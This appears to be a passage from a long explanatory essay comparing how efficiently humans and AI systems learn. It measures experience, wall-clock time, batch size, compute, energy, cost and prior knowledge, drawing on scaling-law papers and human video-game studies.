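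Language models in pretraining resemble the second learner. Developers give them a fixed collection of text, and they can't ask about what they don't understand, whereas a child can point at something and ask what it is. Reinforcement learning agents do choose their actions, but they choose badly at first. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* points out that an agent with unreliable estimates picks poor actions and so collects less informative experience, which slows learning however well the agent reuses what it has stored.

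Freeway is an extreme case. The player has to get a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. Random play and EfficientZero V2 both score 0, while the human scores 29.6. EfficientZero V2 probably made few or no successful crossings during training, so it had little to learn from. A person understands within seconds what the chicken is supposed to do and spends the two hours practising it.

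The experience a learner is given can also be better than anything it would have found alone. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap published in 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. Counting only its own play would put its experience at zero. The recordings show choices made by people who already knew how to play, so the total should include them, with a note of who made them. If a person watches an expert for ten hours before playing, those hours should be counted in the same way.

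## Measuring wall-clock time

The invented agent in the first section fitted 10,000 hours of play into one hour by running 1,000 copies at ten times normal speed. The basic relation is:

T = E / (n × s)

T is the wall-clock time, E is the experience the program needs to reach the threshold, n is the number of copies running in parallel, and s is the simulator's speed relative to real time. For a person, n and s are both 1.

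Only E depends on how well the program learns. The developers choose n, and s depends on the game and the computers. Suppose one program learns a game from 24 hours of play on a single copy, and another needs 240,000 hours spread over 10,000 copies. At real-time speed, both finish in a day, even though the first is 10,000 times as sample-efficient.

### Why extra copies stop helping

The relation breaks down when n is very large. With a million copies at ten times normal speed, it predicts that the 10,000 hours of play would take 3.6 seconds. Each copy would play 36 seconds of the game, probably without finishing a match, and the program would have no time to learn from the results and try again.

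In each round of training, the copies play with the current weights, the algorithm pools their experience into a batch and uses it to update the weights once, and the copies continue with the new weights. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the updates have to happen in order. If training needs S updates and each takes t seconds, the wall-clock time T is at least S × t seconds, however many copies are playing.

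Larger batches reduce S, but only up to a point. An update works a bit like an opinion poll: it estimates from a sample which change to the weights would help most. A tiny sample gives a noisy estimate, so the program needs many small corrections. Once the sample is large, doubling it barely changes the answer. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with this formula:

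(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

Here E is the number of training examples. Smin is the fewest updates that could reach the threshold with unlimited examples, and Emin is the fewest examples that could reach it with unlimited updates. The critical batch size is Emin divided by Smin. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of both updates and examples.

Suppose Smin is 10,000 updates and Emin is 100 million examples, so the critical batch size is 10,000. Suppose also that an update takes one second at every batch size, because the developers add machines as the batch grows. (These numbers are invented.)

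| Batch size | Updates | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 110 million | 30.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 million | 5.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 billion | 3.1 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 10,100 | 10.1 billion | 2.8 hours |

The first tenfold increase in batch size makes training 5.5 times faster but uses 1.8 times as many examples. The last tenfold increase saves 15 minutes but uses nine billion extra examples. No batch size gets the time below 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

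Batch size also affects the comparison with people. A person's practice hours stay the same, so R for experience is 92 times higher in the last row than in the first, even though the learning algorithm is identical. A developer who wants training to finish sooner can therefore make a program look like a far less efficient learner than it has to be.

The formula fitted most of the tasks that McCandlish and colleagues tried, and the critical batch sizes varied enormously. Averaged over training, they were between 400 and 8,000 frames for seven Atari games and about 3 million frames for a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a complicated battle game. Harder tasks tend to produce more varied examples, so a clear estimate requires more examples. McCandlish and colleagues noted that training a Dota agent nevertheless didn't take that many more updates than training an Atari agent. Much of the extra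 work for a harder game can therefore happen in parallel, so it adds more to the cost of training than to the time.

### What later work found

McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a shortcut for predicting the critical batch size from how much the best change to the weights varies between individual examples. The shortcut has held up less well than the basic idea. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size of two language models directly, by continuing to train partly trained models with several batch sizes and looking for the largest one that did no noticeable harm. The shortcut's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude.

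Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off. They therefore trained a model with small batches at first and larger ones later. This run needed 43% fewer updates than the original and produced a slightly better model. If each update takes the same time, the run takes a little over half as long.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical batch size of language models grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. At that batch size, training on a billion tokens takes 2,600 updates of about 390,000 tokens each, and training on 100 billion takes 29,500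 updates of 3.4 million tokens each. A hundred times more data therefore requires only about 11 times more sequential updates.

The 2018 formula also has a flaw at the other end. As Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out, it implies that a batch of one example makes the best use of data, whereas in practice the best batch size for language models grows with the amount of data. Schaipp's alternative predicts a model's error as:

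error = c + a/N^α + b/B^β + d/S^γ

N is the size of the model, B is the batch size, S is the number of updates, and researchers fit the other values to past training runs. Very large batches make the third term disappear but do not change the fourth, so a model still needs a minimum number of updates to reach a given error, though the newer law puts that minimum at a different value.

### How long one update takes

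The limit also depends on t, the time each update takes. *Dion3* (2026) estimates, on optimistic assumptions, that one pretraining update of the large language model Kimi K2 takes about 16 seconds. At that pace, 100,000 updates would take almost 19 days. Reinforcement learning can be slower. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), each update of a much smaller language model took 104 to 115 seconds on 64 chips, not counting the time the model needed to produce the attempts it learned from.

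More chips can shorten an update by dividing up the arithmetic, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. A network's layers also have to run in order, because each one uses the output of the one before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled these delays for a three-month training run. They estimated that, with the technology of the time, chips would begin to sit idle in runs above about 10^28 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest run to date, and that runs above about 10^31 FLOP would be impossible. The limit would rise if developers found ways to use much larger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers.

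Developers also have an economic reason to limit how long a run lasts. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three, and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. At these rates, the same money buys about four times as much progress a year later.

Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change its methods or chips during the training run. If it starts earlier, it trains for longer but with worse technology. The value of a run lasting d years is then proportional to d × 4.05^(−d), which is highest when d is 1/ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's median estimate. The training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach this limit around 2027.

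### Where the outside world sets the pace

Board games are close to ideal for fast learning because a computer can simulate a move almost instantly and run as many games at once as the developers can pay for. AlphaZero played millions of games of chess in hours this way. Coding is nearly as well suited, because an AI system can often test its code in seconds. But if the task is to speed up a job that runs for a week, a full test may take days.

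For a physical robot, s is 1. If each attempt to pick up an object takes a minute, including putting the object back, 100,000 attempts take one robot 69 days of non-stop work. A hundred robots could finish in 17 hours, but someone has to buy and repair them. Simulated robots avoid the problem only if what they learn carries over to real ones.

Biological experiments are harder to speed up when each result determines what to try next. If each round requires growing cells for three weeks, twenty rounds take 60 weeks. A larger laboratory can't make the cells grow faster, but it can test more variants in each round and may need fewer rounds, which is the same trade-off as with batch size.

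Working in parallel speeds up some kinds of human feedback but not others. A company can hire a thousand people to rate short answers at the same time, but hiring more people doesn't shorten the wait to see whether a patient's treatment plan worked.

Even practice conversations can limit how quickly a model trains. In *CLaaS* (2026), a system for training language models continually, an update took 5 to 10 seconds and each practice scenario took 30 to 60 seconds. The updates ran while the model was practising, so the practice determined how long training took.

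### The same number of steps in more time

Language model agents can also be slower than people at each step, which makes s less than 1. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,910 short web tasks, such as filtering a table or moving a slider. A person needed an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task. The benchmark measures how agents do tasks, not how they learn them, but an agent that learns by doing such tasks is just as slow on each attempt.

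In two of the four test set-ups, agents could refer to buttons and other items by label instead of by screen position. In those set-ups, the median agent used the same number of steps as the person on tasks it solved, but the agents took 3.6 to 9.4 times as long, depending on the model and set-up. The slowest combination in the study was GPT-5 mini working from screenshots alone, which took 21.5 times as long as the person. It used 3.6 times as many steps on average, and each step took roughly six times as long.

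The times were also less stable than the action counts. When Guan and colleagues repeated some of the tests, the average number of actions changed by at most 0.4, while average times changed by up to 11 seconds. They therefore base their claims about efficiency on actions. Measured times depend partly on how quickly the model's servers respond during the test.

### What published times leave out

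The training time a company publishes usually covers one successful run. It leaves out failed runs, the search for good settings, the engineers' work and, if the system started from an existing model, that model's training time.

The experiments that precede a final training run can use a lot of computing. Schaipp reports that one research team used nearly a million chip-hours on training runs to learn how to set batch sizes and learning rates for language models, which would take about six weeks on 1,000 chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, artificial training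 data, models that were never released, and other work. These are shares of spending, and experiments can run side by side, so they don't show that development took ten times as long as the final run.

In the first section's invented example, a person learned a game in 10 days and an agent learned it in one hour, for an R of 1/240. If engineers had spent six months building the agent, counting from the start of the project would give an R of about 18. Both figures are valid, but if the same program can learn the next game without changes, the engineers won't have to repeat those six months of work, so the hour is a better guide to how long the next game will take.

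Human times have similar omissions. Schooling also happens only once, and nobody counts it in the time it takes to learn a video game. Calendar time also includes time when the person isn't practising. A learner driver who needs 30 hours of lessons will take 30 weeks at one hour a week, or four days at eight hours a day, if such intensive practice works equally well. The weekly learner looks about 50 times slower, mostly because of how the lessons are scheduled. A fair human time still has to include sleep, because people can't learn for long without it.

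### When calendar time is the right measure

Wall-clock time is the right basis when someone is waiting for the result or has to react to it. A hospital that needs a working system by March cares about the date, and so does a company trying to release a product before its competitor. If an AI system will become a capable hacker in a month, defenders have a month to prepare, whether it learns from very little practice or from the equivalent of a thousand years. The pace of automated research should also be measured in calendar time, because it affects how long society has to respond. For these purposes, the count should start when the work starts and include any remaining development.

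Wall-clock time is the wrong basis for comparing a learning algorithm with a human brain, because a developer can shorten it by renting more computers. It can still be useful for comparing two algorithms on the same machines, as with MR.Q and Newt, where the difference in time came from the programs themselves.

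## Counting compute, energy and cost

Renting more computers makes training finish sooner, but the arithmetic still has to be done.

### How to estimate a training run

For a standard language model, the usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute in FLOP, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (also called weights) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network multiplies a signal by each weight and adds the result to a total, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. Working out how to change the weights takes about 4 more FLOP per weight. GPT-3 (Brown et al., 2020) has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so C is about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

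Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, so N should include only those weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, C is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would make the figure about 18 times as high. Reinforcement learning adds to the total because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them.

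Outsiders often don't know N or D, but they can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed the chips achieve. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. When developers publish too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores.

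Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and that half the models, including most of the leading ones, have no estimate.

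According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic said in December 2026 that its leading models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. A reply there notes that this covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong page, gives a guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos.

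### How much computing a brain does

The standard source for the human side is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. He considered four methods:

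- The mechanistic method adds up what the brain's parts do. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds on average. If imitating each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.
- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain.
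- The limit method uses physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, that is also a ceiling on FLOP per second.
- The communication method reasons from how much information the brain moves around. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

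Carlsmith relies mostly on the mechanistic method. He gives less weight to the functional method, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex computes. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

These are estimates of what would be enough, so the true minimum could be much lower. A brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, and there may be no single number of FLOP that describes what it does. Carlsmith also notes that he isn't a neuroscientist, that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates, and that a computer would need enough memory as well as speed. Still, nobody seems to have a much better number, and the wide range reflects how little anyone knows.

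### A lifetime in FLOP

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second, a person's brain has done the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. Counting only to age 18 would lower this by less than half, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's FLOP per second. The table divides the compute used in two training runs by this lifetime total.

| Brain, FLOP per second | Thirty years, FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP ÷ lifetime | Grok 4 ÷ lifetime |
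|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 1 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1/10,000 | 1/2,000 |

Using Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's compute, training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as a person uses in 30 years. Across his main range, the ratio varies from 5 to 50,000. Even a thirtyfold error in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would affect the ratio less than the uncertainty about the brain's compute does.

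None of these ratios is an R for compute, because the two learners didn't stop at the same threshold. The table compares the total resources each used to learn different things. Grok 4 has read far more than any person and writes in dozens of languages, while a 30-year-old can cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

For a single skill, an AI system can use less compute than a person. In the invented example from the first section, a person learned a video game in 20 hours and an agent needed 10,000. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the person's 20 hours come to 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Suppose the agent is a simple network with 10 million weights that chooses 15 actions a second and learns from each choice once. Choosing takes 2 FLOP per weight and learning takes 6, so the total is about 4.3 × 10^16 FLOP. The agent needs 500 times as much experience as the person, but R for compute is about 1/1,700 because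 the agent's network is tiny compared with a brain.

If the agent instead learned from each choice 256 times, as BBF does on average, it would use about 8.3 × 10^18 FLOP and R would be about 1/9. If the brain used 10^13 FLOP per second, R would be about 12, so changing only the estimate for the brain would change which learner was faster.

The person's total also includes everything else the brain did in those 20 hours, such as hearing traffic and thinking about dinner. Nobody knows how to separate out the share that went to learning the game.

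### Charging people for evolution

The lifetime total leaves out how the brain came to be good at learning. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in a draft report on when developers could afford to train AI capable of transforming the economy. Two of her reference points, which she called anchors, differ in what they charge to the human:

- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation in one brain as it grows up, about 10^24 FLOP.
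- The evolution anchor starts from the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP.

The second figure comes from a rough multiplication. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals, most of them tiny, were alive at any time, and that their nervous systems averaged about 10^4 FLOP per second. Over roughly a billion years, or a few times 10^16 seconds, that gives about 10^41 FLOP.

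Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much compute as a human lifetime, but only about one part in 200 trillion of the compute attributed to evolution. Whether a person appears to need less compute than Grok 4 or far more therefore depends on whether evolution is counted. In her forecast, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, and relied mostly on estimates of how large a network would have to be and how much data it would need.

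The lifetime anchor resembles a training run more closely than the evolution anchor does. A human lifetime and a training run both start with a learner that can't do much and end with one that can, and both store what was learned in an enormous number of connections. Evolution passed on only a genome, which is far too small to hold the settings of all those connections. Most of the 10^41 FLOP also comes from the lives of worms and insects, which someone designing a learning algorithm wouldn't need to repeat.

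But the lifetime anchor leaves out the evolution that produced people's learning algorithm, so a fair comparison should also leave out the developers' experiments. If we count evolution, we should also count the experiments behind the AI system's design. Those experiments use a lot of compute compared with the final run, but far too little to close a gap of 14 orders of magnitude.

Language models so far suggest that a human lifetime's worth of compute, about 10^24 FLOP, isn't enough to match an adult with current methods. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek-V3 about 3 × 10^24, and neither could do everything an adult can. This is weak evidence against the lifetime anchor as a forecast, because the brain might do 10^17 FLOP per second rather than 10^15, which would make a lifetime's compute 100 times larger.

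### The energy it takes to raise a human

Energy has a big advantage over compute because we can measure it for both AI systems and humans. A brain uses about 20 watts whatever it is computing, or about 5,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 years.

But a brain can't develop without a body. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 97 watts, so twenty years of food contain about 17,000 kilowatt-hours, although small children eat less. This excludes the energy used to grow and cook the food and to heat the home and the school.

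We can roughly estimate the energy used to train Grok 4 from its compute. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws about 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per chip. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP take about 350 million chip-hours and 550 million kilowatt-hours. About 32,000 people get that much energy from food between birth and the age of 20.

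At an event hosted by *The Indian Express* in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman compared the energy needed to train AI models with the energy needed to train a human. MIT Sloan ME's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about the energy needed to train large models. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", in which he included 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He also counted the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived, who learned to avoid predators and worked out science. He complained that critics compare the energy for training a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question.

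Altman is right that training a model should be compared with raising a person, and a model answering a question with a person answering one. Even then, by the estimate above, a large training run uses tens of thousands of times as much energy as raising a person.

Counting his hundred billion people does reverse the result. If each had eaten for 20 years, their food would have contained about three million times as much energy as Grok 4's training used. But language models learn from what those people wrote down. If the energy used by everyone who worked out science counts toward a person's learning, it should also count toward the learning of a model that read their papers.

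### What people and models cost

Monetary costs are easy to find but hard to compare. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the cost of people and an AI model playing unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Participants attempted about nine games per session, which comes to $12.78 per attempt before bonuses.

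Most of that money pays for people's time, so ARC Prize also priced the energy their brains used. A brain running at 20 watts uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes, which costs 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or less than a tenth of a cent per game.

Runs of the model on one set of games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the set-up. The cheapest cost about as much as 150 human sessions, or 1,350 attempts at a game, excluding bonuses. In the set-up that let the model keep its earlier reasoning, runs at the lowest effort cost more ($23,457) than runs at the highest ($17,332).

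The fee is a better match for the model's bill than the brain's energy is, because the bill covers chips, buildings and the developer's margin as well as electricity. ARC Prize takes the opposite view. The 0.6 cents for the brain's energy would be a better match for the electricity the model used, which ARC Prize doesn't give. Comparing the fee with the bill shows that people were far cheaper than the model, though not by a factor of millions.

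Neither figure includes the full cost of training the learner beforehand. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training the most advanced models already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, with about half spent on the main chips and the rest on other hardware and energy. Parents and schools, not ARC Prize, had paid for the people's education.

### One training run, many copies

Once developers have trained a model, they can copy its weights almost for free. Each person has to learn separately, even if a thousand others in the same city already have the skill. Spreading a one-off cost over everything it makes possible is called amortisation:

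cost per copy = training cost / number of copies + cost of running one copy

Suppose that training a model costs $500 million and teaching one person the same job costs $50,000. (Both numbers are invented.) For 100 workers, teaching people costs $5 million, so training the model is 100 times as expensive. For 10,000 workers, the two cost the same. For a million workers, teaching people costs $50 billion, while training the model still costs $500 million, or $500 per copy.

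The same calculation works for compute. On the central estimate for the brain, Grok 4's training used as much compute as 500 people's brains use in their first 30 years, so with 500 copies, the training compute per copy equals one person's. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon run on cheap models. Divided among that many agents, the compute for a training run of Grok 4's size would be 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP each, or about four minutes of a brain's work.

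*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that companies can afford "ludicrously inefficient" training because what a model learns serves billions of sessions. By contrast, a person who had to read all the public code on the internet before writing any would never earn back the cost of their education.

Amortisation doesn't reduce the cost of running each copy. Its benefit is also limited because a company usually replaces a model within a year or so, while a person may use a skill for 40 years. And what one copy learns while working for a customer doesn't reach the other copies unless the developer trains on it.

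Evolution's compute can be amortised too. Dividing 10^41 FLOP among the hundred billion people who have lived gives 10^30 FLOP each, which is still a million times what a brain uses in a lifetime.

Amortisation, which divides a model's training by its number of copies, matters when a company is deciding whether to hire a person or use a model. It has no bearing on which of them learns faster, because copying a skill doesn't involve learning it again.

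### How far compute can replace data

Developers can use extra compute to make a model larger, and larger models need less data to reach the same result. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, perhaps 20 times as many as a leading model has weights, so size could partly explain why people need so little data. A formula from 2022 gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference size explains.

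Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this law, named after their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. E here is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict every word. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little data. A, B, α and β are constants.

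Suppose a developer has split a fixed amount of compute between N and D in the best way and now wants to use as little data as possible. The saving follows in four steps:

1. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so with compute fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. The second term then falls by α% and the third rises by β%. At the best split, the two changes cancel: α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
2. The second term is therefore β/α times the third, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
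3. With unlimited parameters, the second term disappears. The third can then grow to fill the gap without raising the loss. The new amount of data, D′, satisfies B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. Rearranging gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which makes the saving about 8.5-fold. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit and estimated 0.348 and 0.366 instead, which makes it about 7.1-fold. With either set of estimates, even an infinitely large model would need at least a ninth of the data. The table uses the 2024 estimates.

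| Parameters | Data needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.5 times less | 2.9 times more |
| 100 times as many | 5.3 times less | 19 times more |
| 1,000 times as many | 6.3 times less | 160 times more |
| Unlimited | 7.1 times less | Unlimited |

The first tenfold increase in model size gives about half of the possible reduction in data. A model 20 times larger, to match the number of synapses in the brain, would need about a quarter of the data. Dwarkesh estimates that the gap between people and models is a factor of thousands to millions, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

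The 7-to-9-fold limit depends on the starting point. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the best split would suggest, because small models are cheaper to run. For example, a model might have 6.5 times fewer parameters and 6.5 times more data than the best split. Its second term is then about four times its third. Unlimited parameters would remove the second term, so the third could grow fivefold without raising the total, which would cut the data needed by 5^(1/0.366), or about 80-fold. Most of that saving comes from reversing the developer's choice to use so much text.

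The law also describes only one family of algorithms: networks of a particular design that read new text and predict the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had at most about 16 billion parameters, so applying the law to infinitely large ones is a huge extrapolation. Compute can also save data in ways the law doesn't cover. For example, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much new text. The Atari programs that replayed their experience saved far more data than increasing model size alone does under the Chinchilla law. Nobody has shown that language models could save as much, but the law doesn't rule it out.

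Loss is also an imperfect guide to skill. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples from the same article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A developer who can't get more text can therefore still make a model more skilled, though the extra training also uses compute and experience.

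## Allowing for what each learner already knew

Prior knowledge affects every count of time, experience or compute without appearing in it, and it comes from several sources:

- Evolution shapes the brain that an animal is born with, including some of its expectations about the world.
- Earlier life supplies facts and skills. Anyone who has climbed a ladder can guess what the ladder in a video game is for.
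- Pretraining gives a language model some of what earlier life gives a person.
- Engineers build knowledge into a program's design. A convolutional network, a common kind of image-processing network, looks for the same patterns in every part of a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner.
- Instructions include manuals, demonstrations and the text in a model's input.

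### Why prior knowledge saves data

In Bayesian statistics, a learner's prior is the probability it gives to each explanation before it sees the evidence. New evidence then changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

Suppose a new game has a locked door and 1,000 possible rules for opening it. Each attempt produces evidence that is twice as probable under the true rule as under any other, so each attempt doubles the odds on the true rule. The learner stops when it is 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

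| Prior probability of the true rule | Starting odds | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 5 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 to 999 | 15 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | 25 |

The learner in the top row has seen keys open doors before. The one in the middle row treats all the rules as equally likely, and the one in the bottom row is almost certain the answer is something else. All three update their beliefs in the same way, yet the top one needs a third as many attempts as the middle one. Someone who saw only the number of attempts would probably credit the top one with a better learning algorithm.

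A prior reduces the data a learner needs by ruling out wrong explanations. But if it gives the true rule odds of zero, the learner can never learn that rule, because evidence multiplies the odds and any multiple of zero is zero.

To allow for prior knowledge, researchers can keep people from using what they know, give machines that knowledge, or give both learners the same input from the start. They can also build tasks meant to be new to everyone, though people still bring general knowledge to them.

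### Taking knowledge away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed the pictures in a game but kept its rules. In a small trial game, a robot has to reach a princess by climbing ladders and avoiding fire. Forty people finished the original version in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty played with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and took about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A reinforcement learning program that rewards itself for exploring needed about four million actions for either version. R for experience, counted in actions, therefore fell from about 1,300 to about 600, although the program had not changed.

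The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and then reach a door. The researchers recruited 120 new players for each version and told them only to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as they could.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
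| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Meanings, objects, uses and similarities all hidden | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

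Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes. So did reversing the arrow keys.

With plain blocks, players no longer knew what to do in what order. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were blocks. The decoys hurt performance more, because players could no longer tell which things were objects. Dubey and colleagues conclude that specific facts about keys and spikes matter less than general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

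In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because nobody could play for more than half an hour and many players quit, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

Even these players could use some of what they already knew, because things still fell downwards and the left key still moved the character left. The LessWrong post on sample efficiency adds that people could still see, find their way around and expect objects to go on existing. If the same elevenfold slowdown applied to the small game, R would still be about 120. So the hidden cues account for a good part of people's advantage, but a large gap remains, and this experiment can't show how much of it comes from knowledge that new pictures couldn't hide.

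Strange pictures might also have made the game harder for any learner to see, so the researchers ran the program on altered versions of the small game. Hiding meanings, objects and uses made no significant difference to the program, but hiding similarities nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. This is probably because the program, though trained from scratch, used a convolutional network, whose design builds in the prior that the same pattern means the same thing everywhere.

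People's priors can also mislead them. In another game, the researchers hid rewards in empty space, away from a visible princess. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Giving knowledge to machines

To build human knowledge into a program, researchers have to know which knowledge matters. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues asked 127 people to play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. In three of the games, people reached the score of DeepMind's professional tester within that time. In all four, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score that DDQN, an improved version of DQN, reached after 115 hours. The comparison with the tester slightly favors the players, because the study plotted each player's best score so far, while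 the tester's figure is an average.

The researchers then varied what people knew before playing Frostbite, a game of jumping between ice floes. These are the average scores in the first game:

| Preparation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 356 |
| None, with birds, fish and other creatures blurred | 417 |
| An 86-second video of a competent player | 1,144 |
| The original instruction manual | 1,848 |

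Without help, players needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. If a comparison starts timing at the first key press, reading the manual therefore cuts about five minutes from the human total, and an agent that can't read doesn't get that reduction.

Blurring made no significant difference in Frostbite, whereas replacing objects with plain blocks in Dubey and colleagues' game more than doubled the time people took. This is probably because keys open doors in that game, as they do in real life, while the birds in Frostbite push the player around, which nobody would guess from real birds. Knowledge about particular objects helps only when they behave in the game as they do in real life. Tsividis and colleagues argue that people mostly rely on a more general approach, in which they assume that the screen contains objects, work out how these interact and plan accordingly.

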